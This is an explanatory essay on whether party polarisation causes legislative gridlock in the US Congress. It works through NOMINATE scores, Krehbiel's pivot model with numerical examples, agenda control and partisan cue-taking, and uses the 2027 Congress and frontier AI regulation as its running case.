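# Does polarisation over an issue cause policy stagnation? Evidence from the US Congress and the case of frontier AI

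## What polarisation and stagnation mean, and how a US bill becomes law

Party polarisation means that lawmakers in each party hold, or vote for, positions close to those of their own party and far from those of the other. In the United States Congress, it was low from the 1930s to the mid-1970s, when both parties had liberal and conservative wings. It then climbed to its highest level in more than 125 years, according to the measurements in *Causes and Consequences of Polarization* (Barber and McCarty, 2013). Over the same decades, Congress gained a reputation for failing to act, and many people connect the two. They think Congress can do nothing about an issue once it divides the parties. This idea is relevant to old issues such as immigration and new ones such as frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the developers who build them.

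Scholars are less sure than some other writers that polarisation causes gridlock. The American Interest's *Polarization and Partisanship* (2015) states as fact that gridlock in Congress "is the product of partisan polarization". But *The Dysfunctional Congress* (Binder, 2015) notes that specialists disagree about whether Congress is dysfunctional at all. *Congressional Polarization* (Farina, 2015), a review of the research for lawyers, concludes that the rhetoric about lasting gridlock is much gloomier than the evidence warrants.

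The testable claim is that division between the parties over an issue causes policy on that issue to stay unchanged. Showing that the parties are divided and that policy hasn't changed would not be enough to establish this. Congress might have failed to act because nobody had a workable solution or because the majority party was itself divided, even if the two parties also disagreed. People also use the terms "polarisation" and "stagnation" loosely.

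### What polarisation can mean

Farina distinguishes three changes in Congress that are usually all called polarisation. Each party's members have become more consistent across issues, members with similar views have gathered in the same party, and the typical Democrat and the typical Republican have moved apart. Political scientists call the second change sorting, and it can widen the gap between the parties without anyone changing their mind. Suppose four lawmakers stand at −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 on a line from left to right. If one party has the lawmakers at −0.4 and 0.2 and the other has those at −0.2 and 0.4, the party averages are −0.1 and 0.1. If the two in the middle then swap parties, the averages become −0.3 and 0.3, so the gap triples while all four opinions stay the same.

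Something like this happened in the South, where Republicans replaced many conservative Democrats. This explains only part of the widening, because Republicans outside the South also moved to the right, and most researchers attribute the larger share to the Republican side. The ideological overlap between the parties has nearly disappeared. Farina cites rankings by the magazine *National Journal* in which 344 members of the House stood between the most liberal Republican and the most conservative Democrat in 1982, but only four did by 2013. In the Senate, the number fell from 58 to none.

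Barber and McCarty reviewed surveys of voters and found plenty of evidence that liberals had sorted themselves into the Democratic Party and conservatives into the Republican Party, but much less evidence that voters' own views had become more extreme. Most voters still gave moderate answers, though some people choose the middle option because they have no opinion. Elected representatives took more extreme positions than the people they represented. Dislike between the parties' supporters has also grown, and it can grow even where disagreement about policy has not. For example, Americans had become less comfortable than in the 1960s with the idea of their child marrying a supporter of the other party.

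The claim needs a narrower concept, issue polarisation, which is party polarisation on one particular issue. It can be high or low whatever the general level of polarisation. The public can also be divided over an issue without the parties taking opposite sides. In the 1970s Americans quarrelled over school busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods so that black and white pupils would learn together, but in Congress both parties were divided internally, as McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009) note in *X-Politics*.

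Splits of that sort have become rarer in Congress because the main party conflict has absorbed issues that used to lie outside it. Between 1940 and 1960, predicting House votes required knowing members' positions on race and civil rights as well as on the usual party questions. That extra knowledge often explained a further 3 to 6 per cent of voting decisions. Barber and McCarty calculate that it explained only 1,800 of almost 600,000 votes in the Congress of 2011–12. The Republicans most opposed to taxes are now generally also the ones most opposed to abortion and gun control. Congress therefore has one strong line of division, and a new issue may or may not split members along it.

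### How votes become positions

Most figures for party polarisation come from DW-NOMINATE, a statistical method based on the work of political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. It turns lawmakers' recorded votes into positions on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) provides the scores and is updated as Congress votes.

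McCarty and colleagues explain the idea with a road atlas. Using a ruler and compass, you can draw a map from a table of driving distances between cities. For politicians, the distance is how often two of them take opposite sides. If two senators both vote on 500 questions and disagree on 200 of them, their disagreement score is 200/500, or 0.40. In the Senate of 1967–68, the two Democrats from Alabama had a score of about 0.10 with each other, so they belong close together on the map. Paul Fannin, a Republican from Arizona, had a score of 0.63 with President Lyndon Johnson, so they belong far apart. Johnson can be placed on the map because he announced his position on many votes.

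The full method locates the votes as well as the voters. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, start from a legislature of three people and two votes. A votes yea both times, B votes yea and then nay, and C votes nay both times. The arrangement that fits best has A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. With hundreds of members and thousands of votes nobody can do this by eye, so the method assigns each lawmaker an ideal point, the outcome that he or she would like best, and assigns each vote two points, one for the result of a yea and one for the result of a nay. In one dimension, with the scale constant set to 1, the chance that a lawmaker votes yea is

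P(yea) = Φ(β·exp(−d_Y²/2) − β·exp(−d_N²/2))

Here d_Y and d_N are the distances from the lawmaker's ideal point to the yea and nay outcomes, β sets how strongly those distances affect the vote, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If β = 5, the yea outcome is at 0.3 and the nay outcome is at 0.7, a lawmaker at 0 has about an 81 per cent chance of voting yea. The chance is 50 per cent for a lawmaker at 0.5, halfway between the outcomes, and about 19 per cent for one at 1.

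A computer searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It adjusts the positions of the votes while keeping those of the lawmakers fixed, then adjusts the lawmakers' positions, then the constants, and repeats the cycle until the results settle. The method ignores votes in which the losing side had less than 2.5 per cent. Everson and colleagues report that a single left-right line accounts for about 83 per cent of individual votes over the whole history of Congress, and that a second dimension adds only two percentage points. For the Congress that began in 2007, McCarty and colleagues put the figure for a single line at about 93 per cent.

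Polarisation is then the gap between the party averages. In the data Farina cites, which run to 2014, the Republican average rose from about +0.2 in the 1970s to more than +0.6, while the Democratic average stood near −0.4.

That gap may reflect party rivalry as well as disagreement about policy, because the scores are based only on yea and nay votes. A senator who opposes a bill because she thinks it harmful is recorded the same way as one who opposes it to deny the president a success. The political scientist Frances Lee, in a book that Farina discusses, examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and judged that only a little more than 40 per cent had ideological content. She attributed much of the remaining party-line voting to the wish to beat the other side. Poole reads the scores as mainly ideological. Barber and McCarty do not choose between these readings and call the scale the "party-conflict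 dimension", which seems the safest name. The dispute has practical consequences, since a party can drop a tactic after an election more easily than its members can change their convictions.

Another limit of the scores is that each one summarises a lawmaker's votes on all issues, so a wide overall gap between the parties doesn't prove a wide gap on a particular issue. Evidence of that has to come from votes on the issue itself or, where Congress has hardly voted on it, from weaker signs such as who sponsors the bills.

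### What counts as standing still

Policy stagnation means that policy on an issue stays the same despite serious demand to change it. Stagnation in the legislature, where proposals on the agenda fail to become law, is usually called gridlock. The policy that remains in place, the status quo, can be an old statute or the absence of any law.

Congress may pass a weak law on a divisive issue rather than none at all. Lee and another political scientist, James Curry, have studied how parties get their programmes enacted. The Niskanen Center's *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* summarises their finding that when parties succeed, it is almost always because they gave up the most controversial parts or chose something uncontroversial from the start. Whether such a law counts as movement depends on what they gave up.

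Drift is harder to see because the text of a law stays the same while changes in the world alter its effect. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less every year that prices rise, though no lawmaker has voted to cut it. Lee (2015) concludes in *How party polarization affects governance* that drift best describes how party polarisation has affected public policy.

Policy reversal occurs when one government undoes what the previous one did. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, warned of it in December 2026 when he argued against letting a bare majority pass laws there. He said the result would be "back and forth every couple of years", in remarks reproduced in Twitchy's *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* (2026). Reversal differs from stagnation because policy keeps changing, but it may be just as troublesome for a company or a state agency that must plan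 ten years ahead.

The definition includes demand because a count of laws alone cannot show whether policy is stagnating. If nobody wants a new law on lighthouses, the lack of one is not stagnation. But if the number of pressing problems doubles and Congress passes only as many laws as before, it is falling behind. Measuring demand requires judgement, and the statistical studies differ partly because they measure it differently.

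Gridlock can also protect liberal achievements. In 2015 congressional Republicans vowed to defund the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but the law survived because of gridlock. Lee found little evidence that polarisation has systematically favoured either liberal or conservative policy. Gridlock is not bad in itself, since some bills deserve to fail. Opinions about it tend to shift with the party in power. The Democratic senator John Fetterman called for ending the Senate's 60-vote rule when he ran in 2022. In July 2026, with Republicans in charge, he wrote that he had come to see how important the rule was, as Cole reports in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*.

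### The path of a bill

A member of either chamber can introduce a bill. It normally goes first to a committee, which may take no action on it. In practice, the full chamber votes on a bill only if the majority party's leaders allow it. The House of Representatives passes a bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote.

The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but it has to end debate first. Senators who oppose a bill can refuse to do so, a tactic known as the filibuster. A motion to end debate, called cloture, needs 60 of the 100 votes, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress of 2025–26 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026), so even a bill that every Republican supported needed seven Democrats to reach cloture. Political scientists call the lawmaker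 whose vote brings a bill to the required majority a pivot. The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can replace, given where the pivots stand.

Both chambers must approve the same text, which then goes to the president. If he signs it, it becomes law. If he vetoes it, it becomes law only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. This threshold matters most under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers. Government is unified when it does. The November 2026 elections produced divided government. Democrats won both chambers, and Donald Trump vowed to veto their legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. With the count unfinished, they had at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after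 Democratic wave victory*. Those totals would leave them six votes short of cloture in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 13 more votes in the Senate and 62 more in the House.

The Constitution sets the two-thirds vote, but the 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a majority can change. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes how Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Senate Republicans to abolish the threshold so that they could pass a voter ID bill. Thune replied that he did not have the votes among his own members. On 1 December Chuck Schumer, about to become majority leader, said that the Democrats would discuss changing or ending the threshold. They are considering five approaches, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), but Trump's veto could make even the boldest of them pointless until 2029.

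Congress can avoid the filibuster on taxing and spending measures through a budget procedure called reconciliation. The Senate limits debate on these measures in advance, so nobody needs 60 votes to end it, and they can pass by simple majority. However, senators can strike out provisions that do not affect the budget, or that affect it only incidentally, which rules out most plain regulation. Supporters of a measure can also attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defence bill. That bill still needs 60 votes to end debate, but opponents of the attached measure must weigh it against everything else in the package.

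States can usually still pass their own laws when a federal bill fails. A federal bill that becomes law may override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption, so a dispute over the bill can also be about whether existing state laws should stand.

Federal agencies can make binding rules without a new vote in Congress if an existing law gives them the power. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues the final rule. A later administration can rewrite or repeal the rule by the same procedure, and a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond what the law allows.

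## How the voting rules turn division into deadlock

The Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto can block a law that a majority of Congress wants. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built the standard model of gridlock on this fact in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He argued that gridlock is normal even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, though many people at the time blamed it on divided government. In his view, the decisive vote on a bill is the one that stops a filibuster or overrides a veto, and winning it usually takes support from both parties. He had already argued in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) that supermajority rules produce gridlock under all but extreme conditions.

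The Congress of 2025–26 seems to fit his claim, though the number of laws passed is weak evidence. Under unified Republican government, it had passed only 121 laws by autumn 2026, the second fewest of any Congress in four decades, according to a Pew Research Center study that Sanders (2026) cites in *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms*.

### Finding the pivots

The model places each lawmaker's ideal policy and the status quo, q, on one line, and assumes that lawmakers prefer whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal. *Pivotal Politics*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Georgia, treats lawmaking as a game between rational players who all know each other's positions. The median lawmaker, m, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, moves first and either proposes a bill or leaves q alone. The senator whose vote decides cloture then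 blocks the bill or lets it through to the president, who signs or vetoes it. After a veto, the lawmaker who would complete a two-thirds majority decides whether the veto stands. If the bill fails at any step, q remains.

The 100 senators can be ordered from most to least favourable to regulation. In this example, the president is at the unfavourable end. A bill for stricter rules draws its votes from the favourable end. It needs the 60th senator to end debate and, because the president will veto it, also the 67th, who is the veto pivot, v. The president would sign a bill for looser rules, so that bill needs only 60 votes. Counting from the unfavourable end, the 60th vote is the 41st senator's. The 41st and 60th senators are therefore the two filibuster pivots. If the status quo lies between the 41st and 67th senators, a range called the gridlock interval, no bill can pass, because a stricter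 one would lose the 67th senator and a looser one would lose the 41st.

If the president were at the favourable end, passing stricter rules would require support only as far as the 60th senator, while passing looser ones would require a veto override and therefore the 34th senator's vote. The interval would contain as many senators as before, but Congress could now tighten a policy that lay between the 60th and 67th senators.

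MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the model with a case about family leave, in which the status quo lies between the median and the veto pivot, and the president is further from the median than either. The median wants a bill, but the president would veto it and the pivot would not help to override him. A filibuster can also block a bill, as it did with a minimum wage increase shortly before George H. W. Bush became president. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book on policy from Carter to Clinton, describes how conservative senators filibustered until the Democratic leaders dropped the increase for the year. The House shelved its own bill, so neither chamber voted on passing the increase.

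### A worked example

In this example, the line runs from 0 (the strictest rules) to 100 (no effective rules), and the president is at 95. In a legislature whose parties overlap, the median might be at 50 and the veto pivot at 58. In a polarised legislature with a modest majority for regulation, the median might be at 35, inside the party that favours it, and the veto pivot at 72, inside the party that opposes it.

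If q lies between m and v, nothing passes. If q lies above v, the pivot will accept a stricter law as long as it is no further from his ideal point than q is. The distance from v to q is q − v, so the strictest law he will accept is at v − (q − v), or 2v − q. The median gets her own ideal point if the pivot will accept it, and otherwise gets the strictest law that he will accept. The outcome x is therefore

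x = max(m, 2v − q), for q > v

Suppose q is 70. In the overlapping legislature, the pivot would accept anything down to 2 × 58 − 70 = 46, so the median gets her first choice, a law at 50. In the polarised legislature, the pivot is at 72 and already finds the rules slightly too strict, so nothing passes. If q is 90, the polarised legislature does pass a law, but the pivot accepts nothing stricter than 2 × 72 − 90 = 54, which is 19 points weaker than the median wants.

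| Status quo | Result with overlapping parties (m = 50, v = 58) | Result with polarised parties (m = 35, v = 72) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | No law | No law |
| 60 | Law at 56 | No law |
| 70 | Law at 50 | No law |
| 80 | Law at 50 | Law at 64 |
| 90 | Law at 50 | Law at 54 |
| 100 | Law at 50 | Law at 44 |

Polarisation delays the law in this example, because the status quo has to move past 72 instead of 58 before any law can pass. It also weakens the eventual law, as the polarised median never gets the 35 she wants, even when she starts from no rules. A letter that Nyhan (2010) published on his blog makes the same point about the filibuster alone. If the status quo is extreme enough, the filibuster pivot does not affect the result. If the status quo is outside the interval but less extreme, policy moves only part of the way to the median.

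In Krehbiel's model, gridlock depends on where the pivots stand and not on party labels, so sorting alone cannot cause it. When two lawmakers in the earlier example swapped parties, nobody's position changed, so no pivot would have moved. The party averages can also move apart because the most extreme members become more extreme, which need not affect the 41st or the 67th senator. A rise in measured polarisation therefore does not prove that the gridlock interval has widened.

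The number of seats matters too, and Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, studied polarisation in combination with it. A party with 60 senators and a president on its side has the cloture pivot among its own members, so it can pass a bill however far away the other party is. The Democrats were in that position in December 2009, when all 60 members of their coalition voted to end debate on the Affordable Care Act. The bill then passed by 60 votes to 39, but only after concessions within the coalition, as Stevenson (2026) recounts in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

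### When the danger grows

An activity without a law of its own still falls under general law, such as the rules on fraud and liability. While the activity is fairly harmless, those rules may deal with most of what can go wrong, which might put the status quo at 70. If the activity becomes more dangerous, the same rules deal with a smaller share of the danger, and the status quo moves towards 100 without any vote in Congress.

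The polarised legislature does nothing until q passes 72. At 74 it can pass a law at 70, which changes little. At 90 it can pass the law at 54. Deadlock over a growing danger can therefore end, though late, without any change in the parties. The new law may then be stuck too, because 54 is inside the gridlock interval. A majority that wanted stricter rules would have to wait until the growing danger had pushed q past 72 again.

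A sudden shock can do the same thing faster. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, identified 35 prominent issues before the Congress of 2001–02, eight of which arose directly from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress and the president acted on all eight. The attacks may have moved the pivots, by changing what lawmakers wanted, as well as the status quo, by changing how well existing law met the threat. Either change can end a deadlock, so this case cannot show which one led to action.

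However, the model assumes that everyone agrees where the status quo is. Suppose the median thinks a danger has pushed the status quo to 90, while the veto pivot thinks the danger is exaggerated and the status quo is still at 70. The pivot will still block the bill. So a growing danger breaks the deadlock only if the pivot believes in it, which may be less likely when the parties disagree about the facts.

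### Veto players and the second chamber

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory that applies to any country. He uses the term "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement is needed to change policy, such as a president, a chamber or a party in a coalition government. A new policy can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it.

On a single line, this means that no proposal can replace a policy lying between the two outermost players. With players at 35 and 72, adding a third at 50 makes no difference, because that player would accept any change the other two accept. Adding a third at 85 instead extends the deadlocked range to 85. More veto players therefore make policy harder to change only if they stand outside the existing range. Tsebelis also argues that a chamber whose members disagree among themselves usually leaves more room for change than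 a united one, because different groups of its members can form a majority for a proposal. Party polarisation makes change harder for both reasons, since it involves distance between the parties and unity within each.

The House and the Senate are separate veto players, and Binder gives the relations between them more weight than Krehbiel does. She argues that unified party control helps Congress legislate, while sharply polarised parties, combined with the need for both chambers to agree, hinder it. If the polarised example also includes a House whose median is at 80, a status quo of 78 stays in place. The Senate alone could have passed a stricter law, but the House majority prefers to keep the existing policy.

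In 2011–12 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. The two chambers passed a highway bill in 2012 after a series of temporary extensions, but it covered two years instead of the traditional six. The parties could not agree on raising the federal petrol tax to pay for more years. Binder counted the bill as a success, although it did not settle how the highway fund would stay solvent after those two years.

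### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Further counting has raised the Democrats' early totals from the November elections. They will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the House they have 260 seats to 173, after a Minnesota recount ended on 3 December with a margin of 317 votes (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The last two House seats, both in Louisiana, go to run-offs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

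If all 56 members of their Senate caucus vote together, Democrats need four Republicans for cloture. To override a veto with everyone voting, they need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means eleven Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House. The House figure would fall to 28 if Democrats won both run-offs. Stevenson puts it at 31 because he assumed 259 Democrats. Eleven is a quarter of the Senate Republicans and 30 is just over a sixth of the House Republicans, so if Republicans in the two chambers hold similar views, the votes are harder to find in the Senate.

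If an issue divides the parties cleanly and Trump opposes regulation, the gridlock interval would run from the 41st Democrat to the eleventh Republican. Republicans could not easily loosen existing rules either, because they would need 16 Democratic senators for cloture and a majority in a House they do not control.

Ending the filibuster would let a simple majority of the Senate loosen rules with the president's consent, but stricter rules would still need 67 votes. Binder told Stevenson that she doubts Democrats will abolish it, partly because a future Republican majority could then pass laws by simple majority too. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer on 1 December, had wanted to abolish the filibuster, according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.

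Because few senators stand near the centre, Binder thinks a bill rewritten to win the four Republicans needed for cloture might attract a dozen or more. In the model, the 60th and 67th senators may be close together on the far side of a wide gap. A dozen Republicans and all 56 Democrats would make 68 votes, enough to override a veto in the Senate. But a bill that had moved so far might lose some Democrats. The political scientist Gregory Wawro warned in Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026) that the party's senators would not all vote together.

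The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), applies the same arithmetic to AI. The firm expects the new Congress to investigate and to use its control of spending, but thinks Congress is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of a single line fits today's Congress well, since Barber and McCarty found that a second dimension adds little. However, their evidence comes from votes that took place, so it misses issues that leaders keep off the floor to avoid splitting their own party. If a new issue doesn't divide legislators along the usual left-right scale, a senator who looks like a firm opponent on that scale might support a bill.

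The assumption that lawmakers vote based only on the policy they prefer is more doubtful. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece, predicts that three Republicans might agree to end debate on a Democratic bill but that the fourth, who would supply the 60th vote, would expect a well-funded challenger in the next primary. Suppose the veto pivot in the polarised example finds crossing party lines as bad as moving policy 10 points further from his preference. He would then block every stricter bill until q passed 82 instead of 72, and with q at 90 he would accept nothing stricter than 64. The piece is one commentator's forecast, and others are more hopeful. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on bills that return powers from the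 president to Congress.

Side deals, by contrast, can make a law easier to pass. If the pivot received something worth 10 points to him on another issue, he would accept a law at 60 when q was 70, whereas the simple model predicts no law. Sanders reports that Trump said before the election that the Democrats would make a deal after a month or two of vetoes. Funding bills create regular opportunities for such deals, because Congress and the White House eventually have to agree on them. The gridlock interval therefore shows where a bill will fail on its own, though the bill may still pass as part of a larger package.

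The model also does not easily explain why vetoes happen. If everyone knows everyone else's position, the median legislator has nothing to gain by proposing a bill that the president will successfully veto. Yet Trump has vetoed twelve bills in his two terms, and Congress has overridden him only once, on a defence bill, according to Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy* (2026). The House upheld both of his second-term vetoes in January 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Threat Sends Chilling Message* reports.

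Some of these bills may have been miscalculations, but lawmakers also have reasons to pass bills they expect to fail. Wallach predicts that Democrats will send Trump popular proposals, expecting him to veto them, to show voters what the party would do after the 2028 election. After his re-election as leader, Schumer promised to bring bills to the floor even without Republican support and show Americans "who's standing in the way", as The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised* reports. The lawmakers in Krehbiel's model care only about policy, so they would gain nothing from such a defeat.

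## How party competition blocks measures that could pass

A bill can fail even when enough lawmakers to pass it prefer it to the status quo. Lawmakers want to win elections as well as change policy, and voting for a bill they prefer may help the other party at the next election. Majority-party leaders can also keep a bill from coming to a vote. The pivot model leaves out both causes.

### Refusing half a loaf

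Strategic disagreement occurs when politicians reject an offer they prefer to the status quo because they expect to gain more from leaving the issue open. *Strategic Disagreement*, by the political scientist John Gilmour, explains why they might do this. Loyal supporters may see a compromise as a betrayal, and the party may lose its advantage on the issue before an election. Accepting part of what they want now can also make it harder to get the rest later.

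In the pivot model, accepting a compromise now can prevent the majority from passing the law it wants later. In the polarised legislature described earlier, the median is at 35, the veto pivot is at 72 and the status quo is at 90, so Congress can pass a law at 54. The next election might then move the veto pivot to 60. If the majority has waited, the median legislator can get the law she wants at 35, because the new pivot will accept anything down to 2 × 60 − 90 = 30. If the majority has already taken the deal, the status quo is 54, which lies between the median and the new pivot, so no further change can pass.

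Waiting has a cost too. Count the cost of a policy as its distance from 35 in each two-year Congress. The deal costs the majority 19 points per Congress. Waiting costs 55 points in the present Congress. After that it costs nothing if the pivot moves, or 19 points per Congress if the pivot stays put and the majority has to take the old deal after all. If p is the chance that the election moves the pivot, and T is the number of later Congresses for which the resulting law would last, waiting pays when

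19 × p × T > 36

The left side is the expected gain from the better law, and the right side is the extra loss from going without any law in the meantime. At even odds, the better law would have to last at least four Congresses, or eight years, and at one in four it would have to last eight Congresses. Nobody in Congress does this calculation, but it suggests that refusal makes sense as policy only when the party has a good chance of winning soon and the law it hopes for would be hard to repeal.

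A party may also expect to win votes by campaigning on an unsolved problem. That gain belongs on the left side, and it can make waiting attractive even when the policy argument for waiting is weak. If the problem is getting worse, the loss on the right side grows, though much of it may fall on people who have no say in the decision.

### Close competition for control

A minority party has more reason to wait when it has a better chance of winning control of Congress. For decades after 1932, Democrats seemed certain to keep control. Republicans could not expect to chair committees, so they had to work with Democrats to affect policy. In *Insecure Majorities*, a book based partly on interviews, Lee argues that most elections since the 1980s have offered a real chance that control will change hands. In *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, an interview published by the Los Angeles Review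 of Books, she says the minority sees little reason to compromise now if it might be back in power after the next election.

The minority party can hurt the majority by withholding its votes from a bill, even one that would pass without them. Voters may take support from both parties as a sign that a bill is reasonable. If the whole minority party votes against it, the bill looks partisan, and the majority alone takes the blame for anything that goes wrong. A minority lawmaker who likes the bill therefore has to choose between a better policy and a better chance of chairing a committee in two years. Dick Cheney, the Republican who later became vice-president, said "Confrontation fits our strategy", according to the Podchaser episode notes for a Vox interview with Lee.

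Leaders also arrange votes mainly to show how the parties differ. The 1980 elections put Senate Democrats in the minority for the first time since 1954. They began to meet regularly as a caucus, looked for issues that would embarrass the Republicans and repeatedly forced votes that split the Senate along party lines. For example, a minority senator can propose an amendment that sounds attractive but would wreck the bill. Majority senators must then either vote against something popular or damage their own bill, and the minority can use their votes in its advertising.

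These tactics also increase the number of party-line votes. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 per cent of roll-call votes in 2025, the highest share in the study's history. The previous record was 74.6 per cent, in 2023. The share depends on what leaders put to a vote as well as on what members believe, so the increase need not mean that any member's beliefs changed.

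Lee's account fits the timing of the rise in party conflict, but so does the simpler explanation that Democrats and Republicans came to disagree more about policy. Competition for power and disagreement about policy grew over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate using the history of Congress alone. They also reinforce each other, because a party has more reason to wait until it wins power when the laws it could then pass would be very different from the ones on offer.

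### Bills that leaders keep off the floor

Suppose the majority party holds 230 of the 435 House seats, and 80 of its members support a bill along with 160 members of the minority. The bill would pass with 240 votes, but the other 150 members of the majority oppose it. A vote would expose the split, anger most of the party and give the minority a success. The majority's leaders can avoid this by not scheduling a vote, as House Republican leaders did with the immigration bill that the Senate passed in 2013.

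In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins argue that this power to block is the main strength of a House majority. They were answering Krehbiel, among others, who held that party pressure on members either has little effect or cancels out, so policy ends up near the median. They argue that even if every bill that reaches the floor moves policy to the median, a party can shape policy just by preventing votes on the policies it wants to keep.

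The majority party in the House can block a bill in many ways. A committee chair can refuse to hold hearings, or the committee can vote not to send the bill on. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, can decline to clear it, and the Speaker can delay it. In theory, a majority of the whole House can overrule any of them. For instance, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to bring a bill out of committee. Cox and McCubbins think such appeals usually take so much effort that the blocking works anyway. According to the summary of their book, the majority party has controlled the House agenda since the House adopted new rules in 1890.

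On the same line of policies, M is the centre of the majority party and F is the median of the whole House. If the majority's leaders expect any bill to end up at F, they will block it whenever most of their party prefers the existing policy. For example, if M is 70 and F is 50, the typical majority member prefers an existing policy at 80, which is 10 points away, to a new law at 50, which is 20 points away. The leaders will therefore block changes to any policy between F and 2M − F, which in this case is between 50 and 90.

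Greater unity in the majority party shrinks that range. If the majority's members are close together, the House median will be one of them, perhaps at 65, and the protected range runs only from 65 to 75. Cox and McCubbins add that members of a divided majority want the power to stop each other's bills, while members of a united one are readier to let their leaders push bills forward. A majority can therefore preserve existing policy even when it is divided, but its success in changing policy depends on unity. This matters for the claim that polarisation causes stagnation, because agenda control does most to block bills on issues that split the majority party. If an issue divides the two parties cleanly, the majority's leaders have no reason to keep it from a vote.

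Researchers measure a majority party's control of the agenda by how often it is "rolled", meaning that a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. Shor and Kistner found that this rate varies widely in state legislatures. In the New Hampshire House, it was 4.5 per cent under Republican control, fell to 0.9 per cent under the Democrats in 2013–14 and rose to 20 per cent when the Republicans regained control. So a majority does not always keep bills it opposes off the floor.

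A low rate of these defeats could also mean that the majority's members agree with each other. In *Party Power or Preferences?*, Cox, Kousser and McCubbins studied two states where the leaders' agenda powers changed without a large change in membership. The majority suffered fewer of these defeats when its leaders had the powers. The effect was smaller than Cox and McCubbins' earlier claims might suggest, but it is better evidence than a comparison of legislatures with different members.

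It is less clear that blocking bills helps a party at elections, which is the reason Cox and McCubbins give for doing it. An appendix to *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* tests for this benefit using many models. Blocking bills had no robust effect on the results of majority-party candidates in any of them, and passing bills had one in only about a tenth. Leaders may be wrong about what voters notice. They may also block bills to keep the support of their own members, which they need to stay leaders.

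### How a new issue becomes partisan

An issue can reach Congress before the parties have taken sides on it. If the president then champions a bill on that issue, passing it also becomes a success for him. Members of his party tend to benefit from his successes, while members of the other party get little credit for them and may lose seats because of them. The other party therefore has a reason to oppose the bill regardless of its content.

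Lee tested this with a database of 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Nearly 4,000 of them concerned matters on which liberals and conservatives had no obvious reason to disagree, such as sending people to Mars. According to a *New Yorker* article by Ezra Klein, excerpted on Longreads, a third of these votes fell along party lines when the president took no position, and more than half did when he took one. His involvement also sharpened the split on issues that normally divide the parties, such as tax increases.

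Lee's article *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) reports the statistical analysis, and her book *Beyond Ideology* has a chapter on the same subject. She controlled for the content of the issues and analysed votes on ideologically divisive ones separately. The parties were still systematically further apart on items from the president's agenda. However, presidents choose which issues to take up, and they may choose ones the parties were already going to fight over. A president's bill may also contain more that the other party dislikes than other bills on the same subject do. The rise from a third to over half probably includes some disagreement that would have arisen without the president's involvement, though this seems unlikely to account for all of it.

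Voters often follow the parties' positions too. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a proposed welfare programme. The generous version offered a family with one child about $800 a month and full medical insurance, while the stringent version offered $250 a month and partial insurance. When students weren't told the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the stringent one. But when they learned which party backed the programme, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered. Liberals supported the stringent version if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. The students denied that their party's position had influenced them, although they thought it would influence other people.

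An experiment like this probably overstates the effect of a single cue outside the laboratory, where people hear arguments from both sides and have time to reconsider. People who already hold firm views on an issue should also be harder to persuade. Cues may therefore matter most on new and technical subjects such as frontier AI, so what party leaders say about it now could strongly affect how voters divide later.

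Activists and donors can then make the division last. A group that cares strongly about the issue finds more allies in one party and helps that party's candidates in primaries. Candidates who want the group's money and volunteers adopt its position. The party's other supporters begin to see the issue as part of a conflict they already care about. For instance, a dispute about how to test a product might become part of the argument over business regulation. A lawmaker who would have supported a narrow bill on testing now has to explain to his supporters why he is helping the other party.

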